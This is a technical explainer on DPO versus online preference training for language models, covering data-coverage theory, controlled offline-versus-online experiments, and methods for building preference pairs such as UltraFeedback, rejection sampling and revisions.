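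RLHF needs less data coverage because its policy can't move arbitrarily far from the reference model. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, which developers can ensure by clipping them. The best policy for those scores must do at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. The best policy's expected reward can be at most 2R higher than the reference model's, so its KL divergence from the reference model can be at most 2R/β. The data therefore only has to cover policies within that distance, a condition called local coverage. The resulting bound has the same form, with a constant that is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller.

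DPO has no equivalent limit, since its implicit reward is the logarithm of a ratio and can grow without bound. It also never generates the fresh responses needed to measure the policy's KL divergence. These responses don't need labels, and the paper uses this fact to build a hybrid of DPO and online training.

Local coverage can also be demanding. With R = 1 and a beta of 0.1, the KL divergence could be as high as 20, and a policy with that divergence can make a response 485 million times as likely as under the reference model. The theorems establish that DPO needs broader data for a guarantee, but not how often it fails without that guarantee.

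Kim and colleagues studied how coverage changes when developers collect new pairs during training. For a simple class of policies, they prove that in the worst case, any method that uses only pairs from the starting model needs on the order of C/δ² pairs to bring the policy's parameters within δ of their best values, where C is a related measure of coverage. If DPO samples and labels a new batch after each update, it needs only about C · log(1/δ) pairs. For δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 4.6 × C pairs instead of 10,000 × C. Each batch brings the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more informative comparisons.

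This analysis assumes that every new label reflects true preferences, which a reward model trained once on old pairs can't guarantee. Kim and colleagues also designed a method for choosing responses that can be worked out before training. This method removes the dependence on the starting model's coverage and needs only two rounds. Much of a fixed dataset's weakness therefore comes from which responses it contains, and careful construction can reduce that weakness.

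### Can DPO promote a good response that isn't in the data?

In the example by Xu and colleagues, the probability of an unseen response can rise from 0 to 0.9. This seems to conflict with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which proves that a step of DPO training does not change the probability of a high-reward response that never appears in the dataset's pairs.

The two results concern different questions. Xu and colleagues ask which policies minimize the loss, allowing any probability distribution, and don't consider how training would reach them. Pan and colleagues analyze one small training step and assume that each response's log-ratio changes independently of the others, so the step doesn't change the log-ratio of a response that is missing from the data.

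Both can hold, for example, in a model that has one adjustable score per response and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training it to prefer response A to response B raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves response C's unchanged. If A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, training moves them toward 1, 0 and 0. Probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 would also minimize the loss, but this training would never produce them.

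Even in this model, an unseen response's probability can change. Suppose responses A, B and C start at 20%, 70% and 10%, and C is unseen. If training raises A's score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5, B loses more probability than A gains. C then rises to 11.7%, although its score hasn't changed, because the probabilities must sum to 100%. The proof by Pan and colleagues leaves out this adjustment.

Real networks also share parameters between responses, so training on A and B can change C's score directly. An example adapted from *The Importance of Online Data* shows that this can be useful. Three responses increase in clarity and have true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the dataset compares only the two worse ones. If the model can represent reward only as a linear function of clarity, DPO learns to assign higher rewards to clearer responses.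 With a beta of 1 and enough data, it gives the unseen best response a probability of 98.9%, while the chosen response in the dataset falls from 33% to 1.1%.

This works because the true reward follows the same straight line. If the third response were clear but false, and therefore bad, the same training would raise its probability just as much. The theorem by Pan and colleagues is best read as showing that DPO has no direct signal for an unseen response. Training may raise or lower its probability as a side effect, but the loss does not measure whether the change is an improvement. RLHF can provide a direct signal, but only if the policy generates the response at least occasionally and the reward model scores it correctly.

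### Does coverage explain the whole difference?

Swamy and colleagues don't think regularization alone explains the gap between DPO and online training. They note that adding to DPO a KL penalty on fresh responses doesn't fully close the gap. In their own experiments, online training stayed ahead even when both methods used the same loss and the same form of regularization.

They suggest that recognizing a good response is often simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn its task from fewer pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well under this simple reward, while DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the pairs. In their summarization experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove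 it. In theory, reward models have a similar advantage on the task Shi and colleagues constructed, where only a few features affect the reward.

If this explanation is right, DPO needs more informative pairs than RLHF even when coverage is good. Shi and colleagues also prove that RLHF can outperform DPO, even if DPO receives newly labeled pairs throughout training, when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the best policy.

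## How much is lost by training on a fixed dataset?

Theory explains why DPO on a fixed dataset might do worse than online training, but not how much worse it does in practice. Comparing DPO with PPO doesn't measure this gap, because the two differ in their loss and tuning as well as in where the responses come from. The most informative experiments use the same loss for both kinds of training and change only the source of the responses.

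### The same loss, offline and online

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such an experiment in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and comparisons from Chat Arena, a website where people judge two chatbots' answers side by side.

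The team trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on each dataset and treated its judgments, rather than those of human labelers, as the truth. The golden model relabeled all the pairs in the dataset. Offline training used these pairs directly. For online training, the team trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label fresh responses from the policy, so online training had no extra information about preferences. The smaller preference model and the policies had 770 million parameters each.

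Both kinds of training used the IPO loss, which is closely related to DPO's. DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference between the two log-ratios grows, while IPO's is lowest when that difference equals a fixed target. The team expected DPO to behave similarly.

The team measured each policy's win rate against a strong baseline, a policy trained online with the golden model itself. As the policies moved away from the SFT model, their win rates first rose and then fell, because training had begun to fit errors in the preference model or quirks of the dataset. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often. Their best win rates were also higher on all four tasks, by a wide margin for summarization and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two. Tuning doesn't explain the gap, because the team tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths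 offline but used only one setting online.

### Five possible explanations

Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap.

Online training may do better because it covers more kinds of response, since it generates new ones as the policy changes. To test this, the team saved every labeled pair from an online run as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the model starts from the same point and sees the same batches. When the team shuffled the pairs, training on them worked little better than training on the original dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. This suggests that coverage isn't the whole explanation, because the shuffled dataset contained the same pairs as the online run.

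A dataset can therefore contain everything an online run generated and still not produce the same policy. A comparison between two responses from step 3,000 is useful then, when the policy might write either one. After shuffling, the policy may receive that pair at step 10, when it would almost never write either. However, light shuffling made no difference, and performance dropped sharply only with heavier shuffling.

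This shows that good coverage isn't enough in training runs of ordinary length. It doesn't contradict the coverage theorems, which concern what a dataset can guarantee when training minimizes the loss almost perfectly.

To test whether offline training did worse because the responses in the original datasets weren't good enough, the team used the final online policy to generate both responses for every prompt, labeled them with the golden model, and trained a new policy offline on the result for 20,000 steps. The new policy was only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the online policy that generated its training data.

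In the idealized theory, the trained policy should improve on the policy that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails here because it assumes the generating policy could produce every possible response. Another possible reason is that both responses in these pairs are improbable under the SFT model, and training can reduce the loss without making either one likely.

The preference models ranked 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies, using their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%, so online training may benefit from more accurate judgments. But among the offline policies, more accurate ranking did not go with better responses. The online policies wrote the best responses even though they ranked the original pairs no better than chance.

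The chosen responses in the dataset also became less likely during training in every experiment, and the drop was steepest offline. Offline training often ranked responses correctly by making the rejected ones even less likely, as policy Q did in the earlier worked example. When this happens, any improvement in what the policy writes is a side effect.

To test whether offline training did worse because the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses, the team tried a "best-of-2" loss, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the better response in each pair. Offline training still trailed online training on two of the three tasks reported, but the gap almost disappeared on Chat Arena. With this loss, shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as online training. The need to train on pairs around the time they are generated may therefore come largely from losses that contrast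 two responses, as IPO's and DPO's do.

The team repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly, and the team could not tell whether it would close. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed faster on two of three tasks, so coverage may explain more of the difference for larger models.

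None of the five explanations fully accounted for the results, so the team compared datasets whose responses came from policies at different stages of online training, looking for a property of the data that helped. A dataset worked better when the SFT model had written at least one response in each pair than when both came from later policies. Widening the difference between the two responses did not help by itself. The original datasets were hard to beat, probably because the team had fine-tuned the SFT model on responses from those datasets, which made it likely to write similar ones.

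The best offline data was therefore close to what the starting model itself generates, so it resembled the data from the first steps of an online run. The models in these experiments were small and dated even in 2024, and a model stood in for human judges, so the size of the gap may be different for current systems.

### Safety and code

Xu and colleagues, who gave the three-response example in the previous section, compared DPO with PPO on larger models in 2024. One of their datasets, SafeRLHF, has over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. If both responses in a pair were safe, the team marked the more helpful one as chosen. Otherwise, they marked the safer one as chosen.

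The starting model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table shows the share of safe responses after each kind of training, and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, a model released by the makers of SafeRLHF.

| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
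| Same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO with four rounds of new responses and labels | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Plain DPO made the model somewhat safer but less helpful. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the Alpaca data used to train the starting model and the responses in SafeRLHF. Fine-tuning on the safe responses before DPO reduced the mismatch and improved the safety and helpfulness scores.

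Removing the pairs with two unsafe responses improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing the pairs with two safe responses raised the safety rate by another 15 points but lowered helpfulness by more than 5 points. This drop is unsurprising, because those were the only pairs in which the team had chosen a response for being more helpful.

In the repeated rounds, the policy generated new responses and a learned reward model labeled them. This closed the safety gap but not the helpfulness gap, and it gave up the simplicity of training without a reward model. No version of DPO in the table matched PPO on both safety and helpfulness.

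The difference was smaller in ordinary dialogue. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. When DPO was trained with new responses and labels, PPO's lead shrank from 12 percentage points to 8 (36% to 28%).

DPO did worst on code. Xu and colleagues used the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama and two collections of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, whose test cases show whether a program works.

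| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's own programs | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% |
| DPO on newly generated programs | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

On CodeContest, plain DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one pass through them, the model solved none of the problems and often wrote meaningless fragments of code. On APPS, the model generated five programs per problem, and the team labeled them using the test cases. If none passed, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

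A fixed dataset can't be the only cause of these failures, because DPO also did worse than SFT when it trained on the model's own programs with nearly perfect labels. PPO's results also depended heavily on tuning. In its basic form, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than SFT. Normalizing the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised this to 44.4%. A well-tuned PPO beat the DPO setups of early 2024, but these results don't show that DPO's loss is unsuitable for tasks with checkable answers.

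### Offline training achieves about half the improvement

A year later, DPO did well on such tasks when trained online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems and on user requests to ChatGPT. For mathematics, a program compared each answer with the known solution, and the model was trained with DPO on one correct and one incorrect response. For the user requests, a reward model scored several responses, and the model was trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.

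The team varied only how often they copied the policy's latest parameters to the model that generated the responses. Offline runs never did this after training began, online runs did it after every step, and "semi-online" runs did it every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The team also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value function. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt and uses each response's reward minus the group average as its advantage.

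| Benchmark | Starting model | Offline DPO | Semi-online DPO (every 10 steps) | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 27.3 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 27.8 | 38.2 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 54.3 |

On these four benchmarks, offline DPO achieved between 44% and 56% of the improvement that online DPO did. The offline responses came from the starting model itself, and the same labeler judged both sets, so the fixed dataset avoided the two usual weaknesses, responses from another model and inferior labels. It did lack responses from the policy as it changed during training.

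Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, so the choice of loss mattered less than the choice between offline and online training. In the semi-online runs, responses that were a few steps old did almost no harm on three of the four benchmarks, which agrees with the results of light shuffling in the earlier experiments. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) notes that even training described as online is usually slightly off-policy, because developers generate the responses with separate, faster software.

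The chat results need some caution. The reward model gave long answers higher scores, and responses grew longer during online training. The team accounted for length when choosing which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval's score also adjusts for it. But part of the measured gain could still come from features that the reward model and the benchmark judges both score too highly. All the experiments also started from the same model.

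Swamy and colleagues found a similar gap in summarization. They also used DPO's loss for both offline and online training, with the same starting model, preference pairs and number of training steps. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Online training had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they reduced the amount of preference data.

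They dispute the idea that fresh responses are valuable in themselves, which they read in Tang and colleagues' conclusion. Their reason is that the reward model that labels those responses learned from the original pairs. They suggest that online training does better because good summaries are easier to recognize than to write. If so, the gap should vanish on tasks where recognizing and writing are equally hard. They tested this in two ways.

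They first asked for summaries of only two words, which leaves little to plan. Online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. In the other test, they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, in the same order. To predict that score accurately, a reward model would need the human summary, and a policy that had it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

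These tests support their explanation, although short outputs also make it easier for a fixed dataset to contain most of the good answers. The two accounts may be compatible. Fresh responses add no information about preferences, but they let training apply what the reward model has learned to the responses the policy currently generates.

### Where the gap is large, small or absent

DPO can score far below online training on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) compared training methods for a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about cause and effect. DPO reached 52.4%, while GRPO, an online method, reached 93.5%. Training offline accounts for only part of this difference, since supervised fine-tuning is also offline and improved the model much more than DPO did.

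The loss also depends on how many labels are available. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) tested DPO on a model that predicts protein structures, where each label requires a resource-intensive evaluation. With 100 evaluations, online and offline DPO performed about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO averaged a structural similarity of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many evaluations it had. The test covered one protein, but it suggests that extra labels help more when developers can use them on the model's newest outputs.

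Online training helps less when a model rarely produces a good answer. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO did slightly worse than the best offline methods and used 46 times as much compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 58.0% of the problems, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and about 50% for DPO. The paper attributes this to the larger model finding enough correct solutions for online training to build on. The differences did not carry over to general reasoning benchmarks, where all the methods scored within half a point of each other.

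When the starting model already solves nearly every problem in a benchmark, there is little room for a gap between DPO and online training. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), the starting model solved 94.0% of GSM8K, and it solved 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after online GRPO. On AIME26, a much harder mathematics contest with only 30 problems, GRPO solved six (20.0%) and DPO solved four (13.3%).

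Offline training sometimes works better than online training. *CroCo* (2026) used DPO to improve a 9-billion-parameter model's performance in Danish and other languages, with a reward model from another developer. On the Danish tasks, offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO changed it by at most 0.2 points. The paper argues that an online policy keeps adapting to the reward model's errors, whereas the reward model scores a fixed dataset only once. This is plausible if the reward model scores Danish text inaccurately. But using another developer's reward model isn't enough to cause the problem, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used one and online training did much better than offline training.

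Online methods can also be harder to get working. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which trained a small model for statistics, tried GRPO with several settings and found that it tended to improve one skill at the expense of another, while DPO gave steadier gains. This was not a controlled comparison, and the PPO results on code suggest that more tuning could have changed the outcome.

Across these experiments, the gap between online and offline training is largest when the task is difficult but within the model's reach, the answers are long, and the labels on new responses are reliable. The gap is small when answers are very short, or when the model almost always or almost never succeeds. If the labeler is unreliable, online training can do more harm than offline training.

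### When a fixed dataset is good enough

Research agents work on long, difficult tasks, and each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker*, the agent trained on about 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts, has 8 billion parameters and searches the web to answer questions. Its developers estimated the cost of online training by running GRPO on a similar model. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimated that training two other agents online cost more than $2,900 and $4,300 in search fees.

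They list their own search fees for training as zero, which leaves out the cost of the web searches used to build the data. They kept 33,000 successful attempts for fine-tuning, and their tasks took about 11 tool calls each. If all of those calls were searches at their assumed price of $1 per 1,000, the fees would come to roughly $370, plus the cost of discarded attempts and of the attempts used for the preference pairs. But developers pay this only once, and other teams can reuse the data for free.

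DPO improved OffSeeker on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, which tests difficult web searches in Chinese, its score rose from 24.2 to 26.6, slightly above the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, an agent four times its size that was trained online. However, most of OffSeeker's performance came from supervised fine-tuning. Other agents in the same comparison also did better with online training. WebExplorer-8B, which is the same size as OffSeeker, scored 31.8 on BrowseComp-ZH and led on two other benchmarks, while OffSeeker led on the remaining three.

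The effect of online training varied widely. On BrowseComp-ZH, it raised the score of one 30-billion-parameter agent from 28.3 to 44.1 and lowered that of a 9-billion-parameter agent from 15.7 to 15.1. The comparison shows that a carefully built fixed dataset can produce a competitive agent at this size. But because the agents differ in their models and data, we can't infer how well *OffSeeker* would have done with online training.

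*Explicit Preference Optimization* makes a more general case for offline training, which is simpler and so suits prototypes and teams with little computing power. The paper notes that most studies favoring online training tested DPO or its close relatives, so a better offline loss might narrow the gap. The paper's own loss achieved a length-corrected win rate of 20.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.7% for DPO.

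Changing the loss hasn't reliably solved the problem so far. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* tested 20 variants of DPO on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none was significantly better than the original. One variant, SimPO, was significantly worse, yet it was the most accurate offline method at 7 billion parameters.

Developers can also combine offline and online DPO. For the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the team tested each method alone and several combinations.

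## Where do the responses in the pairs come from?

A model or a person writes the two responses in each pair before anyone labels them. Tang and colleagues found that offline training worked better when the starting model had written at least one of the two. Zephyr, the first popular DPO model, was trained on a dataset that contained none of its own responses, but developers have since tried several ways to make the data more like what the model itself would write.

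Responses sampled from the model being trained include the mistakes it makes, but not answers it is unable to write. A stronger model can supply better answers, but the model being trained may assign them such a low probability that DPO does little to make it write them.

### Responses from a pool of other models

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which gave about 256,000 responses. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw all four responses to a prompt together, to keep its standard consistent.

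If all the good responses came from GPT-4, a model trained on the data could learn to prefer GPT-4's style rather than its accuracy. The team therefore included models of different sizes from the same family, so that similar styles appeared in both good and bad responses. They also varied the models' behavior by adding a randomly chosen principle, such as one about honesty, to the instructions for each response.

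Cui and colleagues used the scores to train a reward model. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned the scores into pairs for DPO. For each prompt, they took the response with the highest average score as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. They did this instead of always rejecting the lowest-scoring response because it made the pairs more diverse and the two responses in each pair harder to tell apart.

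Zephyr's training runs took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, and DPO required no new text from the model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers in short conversations from 1 to 10, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times larger that was trained on human preferences with RLHF, scored 6.86. Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models of the time in mathematics and code. GPT-4 had also labeled the training data, so part of Zephyr's score may reflect GPT-4's own preferences.

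*UltraFeedback* made preference training cheap, but its feedback isn't equivalent to the human feedback it replaced. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on it as distillation, in which a model learns from more capable ones. That works only while the other models are more capable than the one being trained. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model released in 2024. Training a stronger model to make such responses more likely could make it worse, although comparisons between weak responses can still be useful.

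Using a pool of other models also leaves the mismatch between the data and the policy, though fine-tuning can reduce it. Before DPO, Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. When they instead applied DPO directly to the pretrained model, it learned nothing useful from the pairs.

### Adding the model's own responses

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an updated version of this recipe for a family of open models. The team replaced the older models in the pool with newer ones and again sampled four responses per prompt. GPT-4o rated each response on the same four qualities. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and a random one with a lower average became the rejected response. The final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs.

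For some prompts, the team also added a response from the SFT model they were about to train. They call these pairs "on-policy", but only one of the two responses comes from that model, so the pairs are at most half on-policy under the definitions used earlier. In the list of ingredients, 19,444 pairs, about 7% of the total, have this label.

To test whether these pairs helped, the team generated data for the same prompts in three ways: with other models only, with the trained model writing one side of every pair, and with a mixture in which each model wrote an equal share. Including the trained model's responses gave a better average benchmark score than using other models alone. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding, in a larger model and with a different judge.

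Existing prompts can be reused with new responses. When the team kept the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other public datasets but generated new responses and labels, DPO worked better than with the originals. Their full mixture beat UltraFeedback by an average of 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. They suspect that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models less capable than it. The mixture also had more prompts and different ones, so newer responses explain only part of the gain.

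Four responses to a prompt can form six pairs, and the team used this to expand UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000. Models trained on the larger dataset performed about the same as those trained on the smaller one. Adding new prompts helped more, improving scores on several benchmarks.

The recipe still depends on a pool of capable models, and the companies that provide them can restrict how developers use the generated text. OpenAI's terms, for example, restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

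### Sampling only from the model being trained

A developer can avoid the pool by having the model being trained write every response. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) did this for two Japanese models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The team wanted to release the models without legal uncertainty, so they built training data using only models with open-source licenses. This ruled out GPT-4, Claude and Llama, and therefore any dataset built like UltraFeedback.

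After SFT, each model wrote four responses to every prompt. The judge model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored most responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The best response became the chosen one and the worst became the rejected one. The team kept a pair only if it met three conditions:

- the chosen response scored above 6;
- the two scores differed by at least 2;
- the longer final answer had at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one.

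Safety prompts had their own 5-point scale and looser thresholds.

Suppose the model answers the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk?" as follows. The scores and token counts are invented.

| Response | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "Six minutes in boiling water, then into cold water to stop the cooking." | 9 | 16 |
| "Six to seven minutes, depending on the size of the egg." | 8 | 13 |
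| "About six minutes." | 7 | 4 |
| "Boil it for twelve minutes, then peel it under cold water." | 2 | 14 |

The best response scores 9 and the worst scores 2, so the pair easily meets the first two conditions. The length ratio is 16/14, or about 1.1, so it meets the third as well. DPO then trains on the first and last responses and does not use the other two.

Small changes to the responses or their scores would have excluded this pair. If the last response had been "Twelve minutes", with 3 tokens, the length ratio would have been above 5. The mistake would have been just as clear, but the team excludes such pairs so that the model doesn't learn to favor answers for being longer. If all four responses had been correct and scored 8 or 9, the gap between scores would have been too small. If none had scored above 6, none would have qualified as the chosen response.

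This method therefore takes its pairs from prompts that the model answers well some of the time. If the model gives a good answer once in ten attempts, four samples contain at least one good answer 34% of the time. At once in a hundred attempts, this falls to 4%, so the hardest prompts, where the model has the most to learn, produce the fewest pairs.

Each model also needs its own dataset, because pairs built for one model don't exactly represent what the other would write. The team built 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. *LLM-jp-4* compares the finished models with other developers' models and an earlier generation. Those comparisons show that the whole process worked, but not how much the preference data contributed.

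### Approximating the best policy's responses

More samples make a rare good answer easier to find. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 47% chance of producing at least one good answer in 64 attempts. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) generated 64 responses per prompt, both for this reason and because they argue that the pairs should come from the policy DPO tries to estimate, which is the best policy for the true reward.

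Other pairs are still valid, because the equation behind DPO's loss holds for any two responses to a prompt. But mistakes matter most on responses that the best policy would often give.

Nobody can sample from the best policy directly, but a reward model makes an approximation possible. The best policy, as the earlier formula shows, multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β). Rejection sampling draws a response from the reference model and keeps it with a probability proportional to this factor. Dividing by the largest factor among the candidates keeps the probability at or below 1. The probability of keeping a response is therefore

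exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted. For each response, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the response if the number is below this value.

The two egg responses in the earlier example were equally likely and had rewards of 1 and 0. With a beta of 1, the rule always accepts the better response and accepts the worse one 37% of the time. Over repeated draws, the better response makes up 1/1.37, or 73%, of the accepted responses, the same share it has under the best policy.

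Beta sets how much the procedure trusts the reward model:

| Reward below the maximum | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Below 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 1 | Below 0.01% | 14% | 82% |
| 2 | Below 0.01% | 2% | 67% |

The procedure keeps essentially only the highest-scoring responses when beta is very small, and almost all responses when it is very large. Of the several values the team tried, 0.5 worked best on summaries.

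They first trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons. A 770-million-parameter SFT policy then wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and rejection sampling reduced them to eight. They divided these into four pairs, which the reward model labeled. The table compares policies trained with DPO's loss on pairs from three sources. The win rates come from a language model that compared each policy's responses with the dataset's good responses. In a separate test, people chose the best of three responses, one from each trained policy.

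| Source of the pairs | Summaries: win rate | Summaries: people's choice | Dialogue: win rate | Dialogue: people's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human-labeled dataset | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| The SFT model's responses | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| The same, after rejection sampling | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

In dialogue, most of the improvement in win rate came from switching to the model's own responses. In summarization, people preferred the results from the original dataset to those from this switch, and the large gain came only with rejection sampling. The switch also changed the prompts and replaced human labels with the reward model's. The comparison between the last two rows is cleaner because the prompts and the labeler stay the same.

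Using more of the samples didn't help. When the team kept all 64 responses and ran a knockout tournament among them to produce more pairs, the win rate on summaries was 71.1%, slightly below the 71.9% with eight selected responses.

The procedure only approximates the theory. The team used a beta of 0.5 for sampling but 0.05 in the loss, although the derivation requires the same value in both. Also, all the candidates come from the SFT model. If the best policy often gives a kind of answer that the SFT model gives once in a thousand attempts, a set of 64 samples will contain no such answer 94% of the time.

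The reward model, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary, requires the most work. Someone has to collect human comparisons, train the reward model on them and use it to score 64 responses for every prompt.

### Revising the model's own response

Two independent responses to a prompt usually differ in many ways. One may be more accurate, but also longer, more formal and organized differently. The label DPO trains on doesn't identify which difference made that response better. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues addressed this by revising one response to make the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote a response, and GPT-4 Turbo improved it while changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original the rejected one.

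In one case, the model had to judge an example against a table of five restaurants. It wrote that two were in Paris, but the table listed three. The revision corrected the number and improved some wording but kept the same outline.

The team compared this method with three others, using the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They tested the resulting models on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. They also tried their own loss, APO-zero. Unlike DPO's loss, it separately raises the chosen response's implicit reward and lowers the rejected one's. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, at the best of 18 checkpoints.

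| Source of the pairs | DPO, June 2024 test | DPO, August 2024 test | APO-zero, June test | APO-zero, August test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses from other models | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |
| Two responses from the model itself | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| The model's response and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| The model's response and a new one by GPT-4 Turbo | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

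Revisions used with APO-zero gave the best result in the table, a gain of 7.65 points. With DPO, however, the model's own responses did better than revisions on the June test and about as well on the August one. The team chose each checkpoint by its score on the test itself, which somewhat inflates all the figures.

The difference probably arises because the model assigns the original response a high probability and the revision a lower one. DPO can widen the margin between them by making both less likely, as policy Q did in the earlier worked example. APO-zero's loss separately raises the probability of the chosen response. A developer who trains on revisions but keeps DPO's loss therefore shouldn't expect the 7.65-point gain.

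The harm in the last row is striking because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than the model, and its new responses were probably good. Supervised fine-tuning on those same responses improved the model by 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August. The harm came from contrasting them with the model's own responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that a contrastive loss trains the model on any difference between the two sides, including differences in style unrelated to quality. Revisions leave fewer such differences. On average, the original and revised responses shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new response.

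### Opposed prompts

A stronger model isn't always available or permitted. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had the same model write both responses under opposite instructions. To build a pair about harmlessness, they added a short description to the prompt, asking for a harmless response in one version and a harmful response in the other. The response to the positive instruction automatically became the chosen one, so no judge had to compare the two.

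The method is meant for models that write better than they judge. When such a model answers the same prompt twice, the responses are often about equally good, and its choice between them is mostly noise. Giving the model opposite instructions for the two responses makes the difference larger and determines in advance which one is labeled as preferred. The two instructions should otherwise be as similar as possible, so that the responses don't also differ in ways unrelated to the quality being compared.

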